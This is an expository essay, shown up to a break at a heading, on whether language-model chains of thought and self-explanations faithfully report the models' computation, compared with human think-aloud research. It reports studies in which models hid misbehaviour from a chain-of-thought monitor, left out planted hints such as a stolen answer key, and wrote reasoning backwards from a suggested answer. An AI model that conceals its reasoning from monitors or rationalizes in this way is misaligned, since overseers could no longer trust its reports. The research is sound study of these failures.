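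Each player had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Software checked every 20 seconds whether they were talking enough and, if not, prompted them to say more. A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned each transcript into a diagram of the search. Each point in the diagram is the set of numbers the player has at that stage, and each link is a calculation the player tried. For example, a player who says "seven minus five is two" moves from 3, 4, 5 and 7 to 2, 3 and 4. Another program checked the diagrams for mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or numbers the player no longer had, and the model then tried to correct them.

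To test the coding, two of the researchers made their own diagrams for 50 randomly chosen attempts. Their diagrams agreed with each other more closely than with the model's, though the model's mostly looked sensible. The researchers took an average of just over eight hours each to code the 50 attempts. At that speed, one person would need 816 hours to code all 4,947 usable attempts, whereas the model took less than two hours and cost $74. Newer models would probably agree with people more closely. But even perfect agreement with human coders would show only that a model had interpreted the words as they did, because the player could still have left out a step or misdescribed one.

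Wurgaft and colleagues also had 60 people play without instructions to talk. On the same problems, people who thought aloud found a solution 49% of the time and the others 53%. A difference that large would come up by chance about one time in 15, so the experiment was not quite large enough to tell whether the drop was real. The talkers also took longer, an average of 125 seconds against 118, and that difference was reliable. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts the slower times but not a lower success rate, unless people ran out of time. The same problems tended to be difficult for both groups, which makes it less likely that talking led people to use a completely different method.

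The researchers excluded 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts, nearly a fifth, because people had said nothing relevant to the problem despite the reminders. On problems that required division, the diagrams show no attempt to divide by 47% of the people who failed. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that failing to consider the right operation is a major reason people get stuck. That is plausible, but some players may have thought about dividing and dismissed the idea without mentioning it.

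A more recent study indirectly tested whether people's words contain information about how they think. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had 72 people think aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. They then had a language model write small programs that imitated each person's choices. In one condition, the model received only the choices, and in the other it also received what the person had said. On ten choices the model had not seen, the programs based on both fitted better for 43 of the 72 people, and the average improvement was reliable.

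For 50 people, adding their words also changed the type of program. Many programs that had compared the gambles directly were replaced by ones that first calculated an overall value for each gamble. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the protocols reveal mechanisms that choices alone can't. But they don't say how often the type would have changed if they had repeated the procedure with the choices alone. The better predictions suggest that the speech was informative, though people may not have been describing their steps. For example, hearing someone mutter "I hate losing money" can help predict their next choice even though the remark doesn't describe how they made the last one.

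## Is a language model's chain of thought a way of thinking aloud?

Like the transcripts of people playing the Game of 24, a language model's chain of thought gives a series of intermediate results before the answer. The model writes them before it finishes the task, so it avoids the forgetting that spoils many of people's retrospective reports. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a chain that, apart from its neat layout, could be someone doing a sum aloud. The model has to add 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34. It groups the numbers in pairs, writes the totals 181, 140, 79 and 92, and adds those to get 492.

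A person who says "one forty-four" halfway through a multiplication already has the number in mind, and would still have it if he kept quiet. The text a language model writes becomes part of its input, so writing an intermediate number can be a step in the calculation as well as a record of one. In this respect a chain of thought is more like working on paper than thinking aloud, and researchers can alter the written steps to see whether the answer changes.

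Training is the other big difference. Nobody graded Waterman and Newell's participants on what they said. Developers train models on huge amounts of human writing, including many tidy worked solutions, and then reward them for answers that people or scoring programs rate highly. Neither step directly rewards an accurate description of the model's own computation, and some rewards even make the text misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which the reward depended partly on a program that monitored the chain. The model learned to write harmless-looking chains while continuing to misbehave.

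### What a faithful chain would have to do

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning describes what produced its answer. It is much the same as veridicality in people. Barez and colleagues set four criteria for it and illustrate them with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter writes that 5² + 12² = 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm.

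First, each step has to matter. If someone replaced a step with its opposite and the model still gave the same answer, the step was irrelevant. Second, the answer has to depend on the reasoning. Suppose the prompt contained the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copied the 32 without its chain of thought showing where it came from. The geometry written above the answer would then not be the reason for it. Third, the chain has to be complete, disclosing every important cause of the answer but not necessarily every internal calculation. Fourth, it has to be sound, following correct rules of reasoning.

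Soundness is an odd requirement for a record of thinking. If someone makes a mistake while doing a sum aloud, the protocol is good because it shows the mistake. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason badly and that soundness is not a strict requirement, yet they also call their four criteria, including soundness, jointly necessary. The other three are more useful, and most experiments test at least one of them.

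Barez and colleagues think many researchers skip such tests. They collected 1,000 papers about chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and had a language model, GPT-4o, sort them by what they claimed. In 217 of them, the method or the argument for safety relied on the chain as a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. These counts are rough. When the team sorted 100 papers themselves, they judged that some made little or no such claim, and GPT-4o had counted 14.3% of those as relying on the chain.

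### When a model needs its written steps

A language model computes each token with a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before producing that token. Writing out steps gets around this limit by spreading the work over many tokens. A model may therefore need to write out the steps of a long sum but not a short one, though it will often write them out for the short one anyway, especially if the user asks for step-by-step reasoning.

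Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model's answers depended on its chains of thought. For each question in eight multiple-choice sets, they collected 100 chains, averaging four sentences each. They then cut each chain short after each sentence in turn, and also removed it completely, making the model answer immediately each time. If the model gave the same answer as it had with the full chain, the missing text had probably not affected the answer.

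On algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and the model got 96% of the easiest set right with or without it. On a set of logic questions, the chain strongly influenced the answers but raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, so a model can depend on its written reasoning without becoming much more accurate.

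In a second test, the researchers inserted an error into the model's chain of thought and let the model continue. One problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the correct share with at least four is 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%. When a second model changed the 24% to 20%, the first model continued with the wrong figure and got 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. The model was evidently using the text to reach its answer, not just adding reasoning to an answer it already had.

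If editing a model's chain of thought doesn't change its answer, the result is harder to interpret. Someone who knows by heart that 12 × 12 = 144 can still write out a correct multiplication, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after the answer is settled may be faithful. A changed answer can also mislead, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the edited chain may be so unlike anything the model would write that this alone changes the answer.

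A chain of thought might also help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation, even if the token is only a dot. Lanham and colleagues replaced chains with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy. Rewording the chains also made little difference, so the exact wording did not seem to contain hidden useful information. However, Barez and colleagues cite later work by Jacob Pfau and others in which models solved more problems with meaningless filler, particularly after special training. Hidden computation is therefore possible, even if the model in Lanham and colleagues' 2023 study didn't rely on it.

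How much a model depended on the chain also varied with its size. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) changed its answer after writing a chain more often than one with 175 billion did. The researchers also asked models of different sizes to add between 2 and 16 numbers. Larger models depended less on the chain, and models of every size depended on it less for easier sums. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so they may no longer need a chain for problems that once required one.

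This matters for people who read chains to catch bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite an argument by Scott Emmons and others that some harmful plans are too complicated for a model to carry out without writing down the steps. If so, the chain must contain at least some of the plan, and a monitor could find it. But a model that could carry out the plan without a chain could leave the plan out of its text. Chains should therefore be most informative on tasks the model cannot do without them, which fits the results for algebra and long sums.

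### Planting a hint

Cutting a chain shows whether the model used it, but not whether the chain left anything out. To test for omissions, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again in a fresh session with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete chain would mention it.

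Nisbett and Wilson could only compare different groups of people. A language model keeps no memory of earlier sessions, so researchers can compare the same model's answers across sessions. The comparison is imperfect because the answers may also vary between runs or change with any rewording of the prompt.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used a cue much like the one in the stocking study. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options. A person might miss that pattern too, and so could leave it out of an honest think-aloud protocol.

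Leaving out a hint that gives the answer in plain words is harder to excuse. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that the chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not simply saving space.

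Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. The prompts contained hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the chains of thought in those cases as relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

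The kind of hint made a large difference. The judge credited 79.4% of the chains that followed the stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those that followed the model's supposed earlier answer. Cornish and Rogers (2025) found an even wider gap when they gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which mentioned a strong misleading hint in 94.6% of cases and helpful hints in less than 2%. A helpful hint may agree with what the model would have worked out anyway, leaving little to mention.

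These rates also depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge may have been more generous. The same chains scored 94.8% under a second system, which combined a search for key phrases with a panel of three other models. No single figure therefore measures how faithful the model is in general.

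All the models in Young's study are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026. Developers of several leading closed models now show outsiders only a summary of the chain, which makes the test harder to repeat because a hint missing from the summary may still appear in the full chain.

### The thinking text and the visible answer

A reasoning model writes thinking text, which can run to thousands of words and which many users never read, and then an answer for the user, often with a short explanation. Young searched both for mentions of the hint, using words such as "professor" and "unauthorized". On average, the thinking text mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the answer about 28.6%. The figures were 93% and 0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 99.3% and 79.9% for Qwen3.5-27B.

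Young's conclusion that models recognize the influence of the hint and systematically suppress it in their answers goes further than the evidence. A keyword search counts any mention of a professor, even in a sentence that rejects the professor's opinion. Visible answers are also usually much shorter than the chain of thought, and may omit the hint for the same reason that a person asked for a result doesn't repeat every thought that led to it. The omission can still mislead a user who has mentioned the professor's opinion into thinking that the model reached the same conclusion independently.

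A model's chain of thought resembles a think-aloud protocol more closely than its visible answer does, because the answer is written from the start to explain something to a reader. Researchers who examine only the answer therefore judge the less informative text.

In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), eight models, some of them the same model with its thinking turned on or off, answered questions about 200 facts after seeing a document that gave a false answer. In 71 pairs of responses, the same model accepted the false answer once and rejected it once. The reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar as in pairs where the model made the same decision both times. The average scores were 0.784 and 0.817, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have nearly the same meaning, while unrelated pairs scored 0.140. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the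 same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki both times, but partly accepted that he was a politician in one response and rejected it in the other.

The two responses had different instructions, which may explain this result more simply than the idea that the reasoning had nothing to do with the decision. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found, while the other told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. A careful person could list the same facts both times and still decide differently. The score may also barely change when a "not" reverses the conclusion. In the three models with thinking text, that text differed more between opposite decisions than the visible reasoning did, with scores of 0.709 and 0.787. Most of this difference came from 13 pairs by one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it only modestly supports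 Young's finding.

### Working backwards from 4

Every test so far compares one piece of text with another. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, which gives them the kind of second record that psychologists have tried to get from eye movements.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method of finding patterns in a model's activations that represent particular ideas and tracing how those patterns affect one another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to calculate the square root of 0.64, the researchers found a pattern for the square root of 64, an intermediate step that also appeared in its chain of thought. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had.

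Barez and colleagues describe another example, in which the prompt suggested that the answer to a problem was 4. The model had to multiply a cosine by 5, so a cosine of 0.8 would give the suggested answer. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then reached 4, as if it had calculated the answer from the cosine. Its activations showed that it had started from the suggested 4 and worked out which cosine would produce it.

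A model may not need a chain of thought for an easy problem, and these examples suggest that it may write a false one for a problem it can't solve. Chains seem most trustworthy for problems in between, where the model can do each step but not all of them at once. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so finding no trace of a calculation doesn't prove that there was none. The case where the model worked backwards is more convincing because the researchers found where the 0.8 came from.

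Tracing activations in this way takes hours of human work, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used a less laborious method called a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from activations. They tested three small models on thousands of questions with hints, and left out chains that mentioned the hint. A probe that used activations from before the model had written anything could predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer about as well as another language model, GPT-5 nano, could from reading the finished chain. A probe that used activations from the end of the chain did better than GPT-5 nano.

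Mirtaheri and Belkin describe such chains as rationalizing an answer the model had already settled on. The probe's success is consistent with that but doesn't establish it. A friend may predict that a nervous shopper will take a salesperson's advice before the shopper has thought about it, but the shopper's thinking may still help produce the choice. The probe might similarly have detected that a question was hard for the model and that a hint would probably sway it.

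They also trained a probe to identify which option the hint had pointed to. Its accuracy was high at the start of the chain, fell almost to chance in the middle, and rose again near the end, even though the text never mentioned the hint. This suggests that the model used the hint again as it approached its answer.

### Omission or invention?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that chains often leave out hints but deny that this makes them unfaithful. A model does many calculations at once, and a chain has to present them as a single sequence of text, so some causes will be missing. They think hint tests count these omissions as falsehoods. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to include all important causes, so the two groups disagree partly about what "faithful" means. But Zaman and Srivastava also ran experiments, first on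 three small models and then on two larger ones.

Researchers first ran the usual test, which checks whether a chain of thought mentions a hint that changed the answer. At least 80% of the small models' chains did not. When the researchers replaced these chains with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so the text had mattered even though it left out the hint. They also trained the model to forget individual steps of its reasoning. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

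They also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains would mention it was close to 90% for one small model and below 50% for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava see this as a sign that single chains are incomplete, not unfaithful, but the chance of finding at least one mention rises with the number of attempts whatever the reason for the omissions. If a model mentions a hint in only one chain out of ten, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Someone who reads a single chain would still find no mention of the hint nine times out of ten. When the hint was a hidden label or black squares beside the answers, extra attempts barely raised the small models' chance of mentioning it, which may only mean that they almost never mentioned these hints.

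Their best evidence comes from swapping chains between prompts. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it sees no hint and reads the chain it wrote without one. The researchers add the hint but keep that chain, and the probability rises to 30%. The direct effect of the hint is then 20 percentage points. Next they remove the hint but supply a chain that the model wrote under its influence and that never mentions it. If the probability is now 40%, the chain has an effect of 30 points by itself. In symbols, where *P* is the probability of the hinted answer,

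direct effect = *P*(hint, old chain) − *P*(no hint, old chain)

effect through the chain = *P*(no hint, new chain) − *P*(no hint, old chain)

With the professor's hint, the effect through the chain was reliably above zero in all three small models, and often about as large as the direct effect. With the hidden label, the direct effect was generally larger. In one of the larger models, Qwen-3-32B, chains written with the label present made the hinted answer less likely. The program that checked chains for mentions of a hint missed about two thirds of those that people found, so some chains it classed as not mentioning the hint may have done so. The researchers repeated the tests with dots and forgetting on chains that contained no hint words, and their conclusions held.

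When a hint affects a model's answer through arguments that don't mention it, those arguments resemble the reasons people wrote down before rating jams. Those reasons probably influenced the ratings but didn't explain why people had thought of them in particular. A chain of thought that omits the hint is incomplete and can still mislead a reader badly, because it makes the answer seem to come from the question alone.

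Other omissions are more like the ordinary gaps in a think-aloud protocol, such as the carried 1 that Waterman and Newell's participant was slow to mention. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 to find the perimeter without noting the correction. Anyone who checks the arithmetic can see that a step is missing.

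The cosine of 0.8 is more like a confabulation, because the chain presents an invented number as the result of a calculation. P.S. also made up his explanation about the chicken shed, but his speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow scene, whereas the suggested answer was in the model's input and the model used it. A closer comparison is a student who looks up the answer in the back of the book and writes working to match. Confabulation also has to be sincere, and it is unclear what sincerity would mean for a model, so the resemblance is only in how the account was produced.

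Chains of thought trained to look harmless fit neither description. They are more like the remarks of a participant who has learned what the experimenter doesn't want to hear. Developers increase the risk of such remarks when they reward or penalize a model for what its chain contains, whereas Ericsson and Simon's neutral prompts reduce that risk in people.

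## Can a language model say how it reached an answer?

People often ask a chatbot to explain an answer it has already given. The explanation is a retrospective report, and if the model answered at once, there is no chain of thought behind it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers had traced the model's computation and found that it used a different method.

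### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues started from the common view that single units in a neural network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to read. They trained a second network to imitate much of the first, using 30 million components called features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the text that activates it. To study arithmetic, they gave the original model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. One feature was active whenever one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

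They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features had influenced one another on the way to the answer. For 36 + 59, the graph showed two routes. Along one, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers led to a feature for sums near 92. Along the other, features for the exact last digits led to the feature for 6 plus 9, and then to a feature for sums ending in 5. Among numbers close to 92, only 95 ends in 5, so the two routes together give the right answer.

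The graph describes the imitation rather than Claude itself, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing the activity of features in Claude. For example, when Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a feature for Texas as an intermediate step to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

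The researchers tested the feature for 6 plus 9 in a list of scientific references, where it had unexpectedly appeared. Claude was predicting the year of a paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last digits being added are again 9 and 6. When the researchers swapped in a feature for 9 plus 9, which ends in 8, Claude predicted 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit of the year.

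Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even their best graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. They could have missed another route to 95, perhaps one that carried a 1. But when they repeated the analysis on the conversation in which Claude explained itself, they found the same features, and the path they found contained no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens. Claude's explanation was right only about combining the 6 with the 9.

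Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its parameters until its sums came out right, and nobody specified a method. It learned to explain sums from text in which people explain theirs, usually by describing carrying. If so, its explanation is much like the ones Nisbett and Wilson collected, in which speakers applied a general theory learned from other people to their own case. Anyone who has been to school could have given the same explanation without seeing Claude's activations. But the researchers traced how Claude produced the number 95, not how it produced the explanation, so they are inferring where the explanation came from.

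Ericsson and Simon would not have expected a better explanation, because on their theory a sum done in a single step leaves nothing to report, and Claude wrote nothing between the question and the 95. But unlike a person, a language model can still draw on numbers that it computed and stored for each earlier token while it generates an explanation. Those numbers may hold some trace of how it added, and several research groups have looked for signs that models can use such traces.

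### What should count as introspection

A model could also describe its own workings correctly by luck, or because it had read about them. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. They leave open whether the model is conscious of anything.

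Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the definition with two conversations. In one, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. They concede that a few of the other steps could correspond to something in the model. The rhymes in the opening lines, for instance, would have influenced the later ones. But they think by far the best explanation is that Gemini was imitating what people write about their poems.

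The other conversation was about temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Comșa and Shanahan set the temperature of Gemini 1.0 Pro without telling the model its value, then asked whether it was high or low. At a low setting, the model described its recent responses as consistent and focused, and correctly estimated that its temperature was relatively low. At a high setting, the same prompt produced a rambling denial that the model had a temperature at all. Comșa and Shanahan count the correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature had affected the text and the text had affected the estimate.

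A stranger who read the same text could have made the same estimate, so the model's estimate would not show introspection by Nisbett and Wilson's standard. The model was like the man who learns from a mirror that he is angry. Comșa and Shanahan's causal condition is still useful because it excludes lucky guesses. To exclude well-informed guesses as well, researchers need to compare the model's estimates with those of an observer who has read the same text.

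### Comparing a model with an observer

Models are convenient for this test because researchers can choose an observer that closely resembles the model it observes and show it as much of that model's behaviour as they like. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to imaginary prompts, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did, even though both had learned from the same data, so it seemed to be using information that was not in the data.

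The advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and the models are now long out of date. It is also unclear what kind of self-knowledge was involved. A woman asked whether she would choose the window seat on a flight can imagine booking the ticket and notice which seat she picks. She may predict her choice better than a friend who has studied her past bookings, yet still be unable to say why she prefers the window. The model may similarly have worked out its answer to the imaginary prompt and then described that answer. That would be knowledge of the product of its thinking, which Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people have.

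In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues looked for the same advantage in models' knowledge of language and did not find it. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can check whether it assigns a higher probability to "the keys are on the table" than to "the keys is on the table" without asking it anything. Song's team measured these probabilities, then asked the models which sentences were grammatical. If a model could draw on its own probabilities, its answers should fit them better than they fit those of another, very similar model, but they did not.

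The two results don't contradict each other, because Binder's team had trained their models to predict themselves and Song's had not. But Song's comparison is the stricter test. An observer that works differently from the model it is predicting may do badly only because that model's behavior is hard for it to learn. A very similar model doesn't have this difficulty, and when Song's team used one as the observer, the model's advantage in predicting itself disappeared.

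Also in 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues adapted Morris and colleagues' experiment on rented homes. They chose random weights for attributes such as how quiet or bright a flat was, then trained versions of GPT-4o on examples of choices that followed these weights but did not state them. When the researchers asked the models how much each attribute mattered, their answers matched the weights fairly well. Further training on such questions made the answers more accurate, including for kinds of choice that the training had not covered.

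This design removes two difficulties of the human experiments. The experimenters set the weights themselves, so they did not have to estimate them from a hundred choices. Because the weights were random, the model could not have got the right answer from general beliefs about what people want in a flat. One problem from the human experiments remains. Training a model to choose quiet flats may make it more likely to write that quiet matters, just as a woman who loves a good kitchen can say so without remembering any of her choices. The report would then be accurate, and an outsider who had never seen the model choose could not have given it, but it would describe a preference rather than the steps of a decision.

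### Training models to describe themselves

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should make this kind of agreement a regular goal of training. Developers normally score each response by itself, but the paper proposes that they also score a model's description of its behaviour against what it does on other prompts. If a model writes that it would refuse one request but not another, for example, a training program can present both requests and score the description 0 if the model behaves as it predicted and −1 if it doesn't, so no one has to know the right description beforehand.

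A model can raise this score either by describing its behaviour more accurately or by changing its behaviour to fit the description. Pres and colleagues see uses for both. A developer might want a model that claims to be impartial to become impartial. But a researcher who wants to find out how a model already works has to keep its behaviour from changing during training, or the training will change the behaviour to match the description. Something like this happened to the people who wrote down reasons for liking a jam and then rated it in line with those reasons.

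Checking the explanation against behaviour also wouldn't have corrected Claude's account of 36 + 59, because carrying the 1 also gives 95, and it gives the right answer to every other sum that the program might use as a check. To expose the mistake, the program would have to compare the explanation with what happens inside the model. Pres and colleagues mention one way to do this, which is to have a model explain how its output would change if researchers replaced some of its activations. A model that had learned to do this for addition might predict that replacing the feature for 6 plus 9 would change only the last digit. Researchers would first have to carry out many such replacements to get the right answers for training.

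### When a document contradicts what a model has learned

Jeripity Venkata, whose false documents about 200 facts came up in connection with chains of thought, also examined whether models report which of two conflicting sources they relied on, which none of the studies above did. A model that accepts a false claim from a document should credit the document. A program searched 2,263 responses in which models had accepted such a claim, looking for statements that the model had known the false fact independently. The share flagged ranged from 3.6% for DeepSeek R1 to 15.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. In one flagged response, Llama supported a false document about The Hague by citing a nonexistent village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska.

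About 40% of the flagged responses were false alarms, so models claimed independent knowledge even less often than these figures suggest. But these low rates are weak evidence about whether models can identify where an answer came from. Roughly two thirds of the 2,263 responses must have come from prompts that told the model to use only the document, which gave it little reason to claim that it already knew the answer.

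The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For obscure facts, they gave slightly higher ratings when they had known the right answer before seeing the document, and they were more likely to follow the document when their ratings were low. The correlation between ratings and earlier knowledge was 0.134, so earlier knowledge accounts for about 2% of the variation in ratings. Jeripity Venkata concludes that people who monitor models should look at their expressions of confidence rather than their arguments, because the confidence reflects genuine self-knowledge and the arguments do not.

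Such a weak correlation is limited evidence for that conclusion. The models wrote out their reasoning before they rated their confidence, so they may have based the ratings on how hesitant the reasoning was, which any reader could do. An observer comparison could test this too. Another model would read the reasoning and predict whether the first model had known the fact. If those predictions were as accurate as the first model's own ratings, the ratings would not be evidence of special self-knowledge.

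### Putting a concept into the activations

All these tests compare a report with behaviour, because researchers usually don't know what a model's activations contain. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, lead author on the addition study, got round this by adding a chosen concept to the activations, a technique called concept injection. A researcher records a model's activations while it reads about a concept, subtracts its activations on other text, and treats the difference as a pattern for the concept. The researcher later adds this pattern to the model's activations while it works on something unrelated, and asks whether it notices an injected thought.

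Claude Opus 4.1, the most successful model Lindsey tested, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, for example, the model reported a thought about loudness or shouting. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It missed weaker injections, and with stronger ones it tended to talk about the concept without detecting the injection.

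A trial counted only if the model reported noticing something before it named the concept, because injecting a pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" in answer to any question, including which concept somebody has injected. Similarly, the students who memorized "ocean–moon" became more likely to say "Tide", and most of them never suspected the word pair.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a stricter version on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller model that anyone can download. They added the pattern only while the model processed an opening exchange with wording fixed in advance, then removed it and asked whether they had injected a concept. The wording was the same with or without the injection, so the model could not infer the answer from anything strange in its own words. The pattern was also no longer affecting its activations when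 the question came. The model could detect the injection only from the numbers it had stored while reading the opening exchange.

When asked a plain question, the model almost always denied that anything had happened. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a summary of Lindsey's results and a document explaining how information from earlier text can reach later tokens. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. Averaging the share of injections detected and the share of ordinary trials correctly identified gives an accuracy of (39.9 + 99.2) / 2, or about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

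The researchers also looked at what the model would have answered if its calculation had stopped at an earlier layer. Around layer 60 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%, but the last few layers lowered it. The model's activations therefore contained information about the injection even though it mostly answered "no". An experimenter who read only its answers to the plain question would have concluded that it could not detect injections.

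An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked this by asking factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the answers barely changed. Answers changed more on questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, with the probability of "yes" changing by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some wordings of the prompt, that probability changed more for the confusing questions than for the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore be that an injection changes a model's answers when the model is already uncertain.

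Better evidence comes from asking which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the most favourable prompt, layer 62 identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Random noise could not produce these results, but priming could account for some of them. A pattern for death in the model's stored numbers may make the word "death" stand out more in a list even if the model has not detected an intrusion.

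The wording of the prompt affected accuracy to a degree that is hard to explain. The model reached 84% accuracy when the researchers gave it a passage of meaningless filler text and then asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient. It did at least as well when they told it, wrongly, that they had retrained it as when they correctly described the change to its activations, so it could not tell what kind of change they had made. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

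These experiments are the best evidence so far that a model's report can depend on its internal state as well as on the text it is given. But detecting a pattern that researchers have injected does not amount to describing ordinary computation. A person may notice at once that someone has moved the furniture in his living room without knowing how he recognises the room. Nobody has shown that a model that can report an injected concept is any better at explaining how it added 36 and 59.

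### Translating activations into English

If models are poor at describing their own activations when asked, researchers can try to train a system that describes them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues did this for three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the model's activations from one layer, at one token, and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the original activations from those paragraphs alone.

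As Anthropic explains in a summary for general readers, nobody knows what a given set of activations encodes, so nobody can check the verbalizer's text directly. The researchers instead count a text as good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activations from it, and they train both parts to improve the result. They measure success like this:

fraction of variance recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

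If guessing the mean gives an average error of 10 and the reconstructor's average error is 3, the fraction is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always guessing the mean would score 0. The three autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so two programs trained together could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each token, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style. To look for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the meaning of the sentences.

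The verbalizer is a modified copy of the model under study. It describes a snapshot of that model's state, much as an observer with unusually good instruments would. The model under study doesn't answer a question itself, so the verbalizer's text isn't a self-report in the ordinary sense, even though Anthropic describes the method as training Claude to explain its own activations.

### From rabbit to mouse

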